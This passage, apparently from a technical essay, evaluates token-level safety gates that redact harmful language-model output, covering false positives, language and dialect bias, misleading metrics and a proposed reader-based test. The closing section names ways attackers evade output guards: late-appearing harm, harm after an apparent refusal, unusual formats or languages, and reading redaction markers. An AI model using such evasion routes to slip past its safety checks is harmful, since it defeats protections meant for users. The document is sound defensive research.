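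Kim then tried to block the idea instead of the word. A smaller model drafted the next ten tokens, and if the draft touched on the forbidden topic, the system lowered the probability of every token in it. This cut the speed from 10.1 to 3.5 tokens per second. One test prompt contained a recommendation to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park, a question about the best thing to do in San Francisco, and conflicting instructions about sandwiches. The answer never used the word "sandwich", but it included a remark about not mentioning "a specific type meal". It also left out the harmless suggestion to sit in the park.

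A later experiment measured the same tendency over many prompts, though its models avoided concepts because of an instruction rather than a gate. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and told it not to mention a related concept, such as a white bear. They used 17 concepts in 136 contexts. Explicit mentions fell from 10.0%, when the prompt didn't bring up the concept, to zero with the instruction. Yet the texts were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without the instruction, by 0.012 on the similarity measure (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021).

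The drift is small, and some of it is desirable. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care. The finding is most relevant to gates that redact only the displayed text, because they also leave the redacted word in the generator's context. Linear probes could still detect the forbidden concepts in the models' hidden states, although Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that this doesn't prove those states caused the drift.

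### When no other word will do

Blocking a word works only if the model has a suitable replacement. *Antislop* (2025), a method for suppressing overused words, gives the example of an essay on tapestry weaving with "tapestry" on the banned list. After "The art of", the model assigns "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. A hard ban would produce an essay about the wrong art form. The method therefore also offers a soft ban, which here divides the banned word's probability by 100. "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099 but is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural", so the system still uses it.

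That is sensible for style but risky for safety, as the earlier example of "dose" after "double the" showed. The probabilities alone don't show whether a word has no alternative because the topic requires it or because the generator is already halfway through a harmful phrase.

Words in program code have even fewer substitutes. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocked the most likely candidates at the start of each word. In prose, models could fall back on synonyms and roundabout phrasing, but in code they often had no working alternative to a keyword such as "return" or "for". Hiding one keyword can stop a program from running. Harmless code also contains words that look dangerous, such as "kill", a standard command for ending a process. Token-level redaction therefore seems a poor fit for answers that contain code.

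Broad bans cause a similar problem in prose. Candussio and colleagues used one method that banned every token sharing a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem. When a card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", this method banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles such as "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"). Their other method waited for a complete word before comparing it with the list, and rewound the generator if it matched. This avoids most accidental bans, but the generator has to redo some of the text.

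### Who gets the false alarms?

Some users get far more false positives than others, which average error rates don't show. The best-studied group is people who ask harmless questions in alarming words. Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard on XSTest, which consists of such questions and answers. It flagged 14.1% of the 368 safe responses (about 52) after its first phase of training and 5.4% (about 20) after the second.

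In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37.4% of the false positives on the benchmarks came within the first three tokens of the response. A user whose answer stops there gets no information, even if the generator was about to refuse or give a safety warning. As in the matched-pair test, the guard seems to have been reacting to the question. At the first token, its scores averaged 0.59 for the safe responses it wrongly flagged and 0.24 for the others.

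Adding safe examples about sensitive subjects to the training data can reduce false positives but make the guard miss more harmful text. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful responses. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard had learned to treat the whole subject as safe.

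Error rates also vary with the user's language. The next table shows results for HaloGuard's multilingual version on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. The last column is an estimate based on the first two columns and the share of responses that are harmful (16.6%).

| Language | Safe responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 20% |
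| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 22% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 36% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 45% |

For Hindi speakers, the guard stops nearly three times as many harmless answers as it does for English speakers, and misses nearly five times as many harmful ones. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because reducing one would increase the other.

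Missing token labels don't seem to be the main cause. The multilingual training data didn't mark where harm begins, so training treated every harmful response in it as unsafe from the first token. But this was also true of the Spanish data, and the guard's F1 in Spanish was 88.4, slightly higher than in English. The underlying model may be weaker in Hindi and Thai, or the translations may be worse. Lenin and colleagues also note that each training example was in a single language, so the guard may perform poorly when people mix languages in one message.

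These results don't cover dialects or text about particular groups of people, and the older evidence on both is discouraging. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with methods such as removing training documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective API still rated as probably toxic contained the word "gay". A gate trained on such a detector's labels could learn to redact the word, and readers would then see a group's name hidden as if it were obscene.

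Dialect produced a similar bias. The researchers prompted the model with tweets in African-American English and in English associated with white Americans. Before filtering, the detector flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. Human raters saw hardly any difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10. The two measures differ, and the human comparison used only 100 samples per group, but together the results suggest that the detector was partly reacting to the dialect. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting the tweets in African-American English than the other tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

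Modern gates learn from different labels and much larger models, so the size of these gaps may have changed a lot since 2021. The gaps still arise the same way, because a gate learns to repeat its labeller's mistakes. Anyone deploying a gate should measure false positives separately by dialect and by the group a text is about.

### What the usual measures miss

Token-level F1 counts every token equally. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, a gate with 20 false positives and 10 false negatives had an F1 of 0.73. The score would be the same whether the 20 wrongly hidden words were all "the" or all "not", and whether the 10 missed words were prepositions or the quantities in a dangerous recipe.

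General benchmarks have a different weakness, in that their questions rarely set off the gate. Mei and colleagues write that HiddenGuard keeps its answers fluent and comprehensible, and rely on MMLU-Pro and MT-Bench for evidence that it leaves general ability intact. Li, Wu and colleagues likewise report that Kelp lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.74 to 7.66 when one flagged token was enough to reject a response. MT-Bench has 80 general questions scored from 1 to 10. If a refusal gets a 1, the drop corresponds to refusing about one answer in 84. That is reassuring for ordinary questions, but it is little evidence of how the gate would handle a nurse's question on overdoses. An average score also can't show whether the gate ruined one answer or slightly damaged many.

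The share of harmful responses can be misleading too. In the same experiment, Kelp cut this share from 16.5% to 2.0% on WildGuard, but the researchers measured it after replacing every response that Kelp flagged with a standard refusal. A gate that flagged everything would therefore score 0%. The replacement also removes the text that a reader would have seen before the alarm, so the share doesn't count that text. Neither headline figure shows how many harmless responses Kelp replaced, which matters to users. Kelp's streaming F1 on this dataset was 0.83, and if both results come from the same 1,725 responses, Kelp must have replaced about 65 harmless ones, or 4.5% of them.

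Fluency measures can miss even extreme bias. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much a filter can raise a model's average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If the filter accepts any text of $n$ tokens with probability at least $\epsilon$, the loss on it rises by at most

$\dfrac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$

If a filter rejects 99% of all texts about actresses, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. The unfiltered model's loss on such texts was about 3.41, so the loss would rise by little more than 1% even though the filter had almost eliminated the subject.

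Automatic harm detectors also become less informative as a gate improves, because false alarms make up more of what they report once most of the real harm is gone. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, people disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained after the strongest interventions. Benchmark labels have errors as well. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 of an intermediate guard's apparent mistakes, they judged only two-thirds to be genuine and attributed the rest to wrong labels or differences between policies. Developers have an interest in explaining mistakes this way, but even half that amount would matter when guards differ by two or three points.

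A language model used as the judge may have particular trouble with damaged text. If it has to decide only whether an answer is harmful, it can correctly pass a useless one, such as Kim's reply about "a specific type meal." It may also underestimate what a person can work out from the remaining words. Candussio and colleagues gave two models the human descriptions from which people had guessed 85% to 95% of the words. The better model, with 4 billion parameters, had the right word's first token among its ten most likely guesses for only 10% of the spontaneous descriptions and 25% of the written ones. The other did so for 0% and 2.5%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and much stronger ones now exist. Even so, developers should compare a judge with human readers before they trust it to decide whether a redacted text still reveals what was removed.

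### A test that would catch these errors

A better test would use pairs of prompts on the same subject, one that leads to a harmless answer and one that leads to an answer with both useful and harmful parts. HaloGuard's matched pairs already test whether a guard stops the right response. A test of redaction and replacement also needs two lists for each answer, written before the gate runs: the harmless facts a reader should still get, and the harmful ones a reader shouldn't.

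Readers who see only the question and the displayed text would then report which harmless facts they can still state, which harmful facts they can work out, and whether the text now contains a claim that the original didn't. Suppose the original answer is "Take one tablet with food. Do not combine it with cold remedies. If the pain returns early, double the dose." It contains three harmless facts (one tablet, with food, no cold remedies) and one piece of harmful advice. In the table, each word counts as one token, and the words "double the dose" are labeled for removal.

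| Words the gate hides | Token F1 | Harmless facts kept | Harmful advice recoverable | Misleading claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "double the dose" | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | No | No |
| "double" and "dose" | 0.80 | 3 of 3 | No | No |
| "double the dose" and "food" | 0.86 | 2 of 3 | No | No |
| "double the dose" and "not", without markers | 0.86 | 2 of 3 | No | Yes |
| "dose" | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | Yes | No |

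A gate that loses "food" and a gate that loses "not" get the same token F1, although only losing "not" gives the reader a dangerous instruction. Both also score higher than the gate that leaves "the" visible, which does no harm.

The three results should be reported separately, because in an average, keeping many harmless facts could offset a few dangerous reversals. As a control, readers should also judge the answer without a gate, since the generator may have made a misleading claim itself. Two further controls, a gate that hides everything and one that hides random words at the same rate as the learned gate, would show how much of the score comes from hiding a lot of text.

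Misleading edits are likely to be rare, so the test has to be fairly large. If readers find none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they'd need to check about 3,000 answers without finding any. A model could check the answers first and send doubtful ones to people, provided the people also check a random sample of the answers it passed.

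### New topics and deliberate evasion

A gate that does well on such a test may still fail on subjects its training didn't cover. HaloGuard's second training phase had quite different effects on two benchmarks, even though the new training data drew on the guard's errors on both. On WildGuardTest, false positives fell from 14.1% to 4.9% of safe responses, but the share of harmful responses missed rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. On Aegis 2.0, misses fell from 23.9% to 7.9%, while false positives barely moved, from 27.7% to 27.0%. The effect would be even harder to predict on a subject that nobody had examined. To estimate it, a developer should hold back whole subjects from training, not just individual prompts.

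People who try to evade a gate make prediction even harder, because they look for whatever the test left out. Lenin and colleagues track three broad weaknesses in output guards: harm that appears late in a response, harm that follows an apparent refusal, and harm in an unusual format or another language. Attacks of all three kinds exploit a gate's reliance on position or surface form. In a weekly cycle, outside testers attack the combined prompt and response guards for four days, then developers spend three days retraining the guards on the successful attacks. The developers add each attack to the training data of the guard that should have stopped it. For the response guard, they also add a safe answer to the same prompt, so that the guard doesn't simply learn to block the question.

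Redaction gives an attacker more information than a refusal does, because every marker shows which words the gate flagged. A service could limit this by hiding whole sentences, or by stopping the reply instead of redacting it after repeated flags in one conversation. Both measures would also remove some harmless text from ordinary users' replies, and users whose harmless questions set off the gate would again lose the most.
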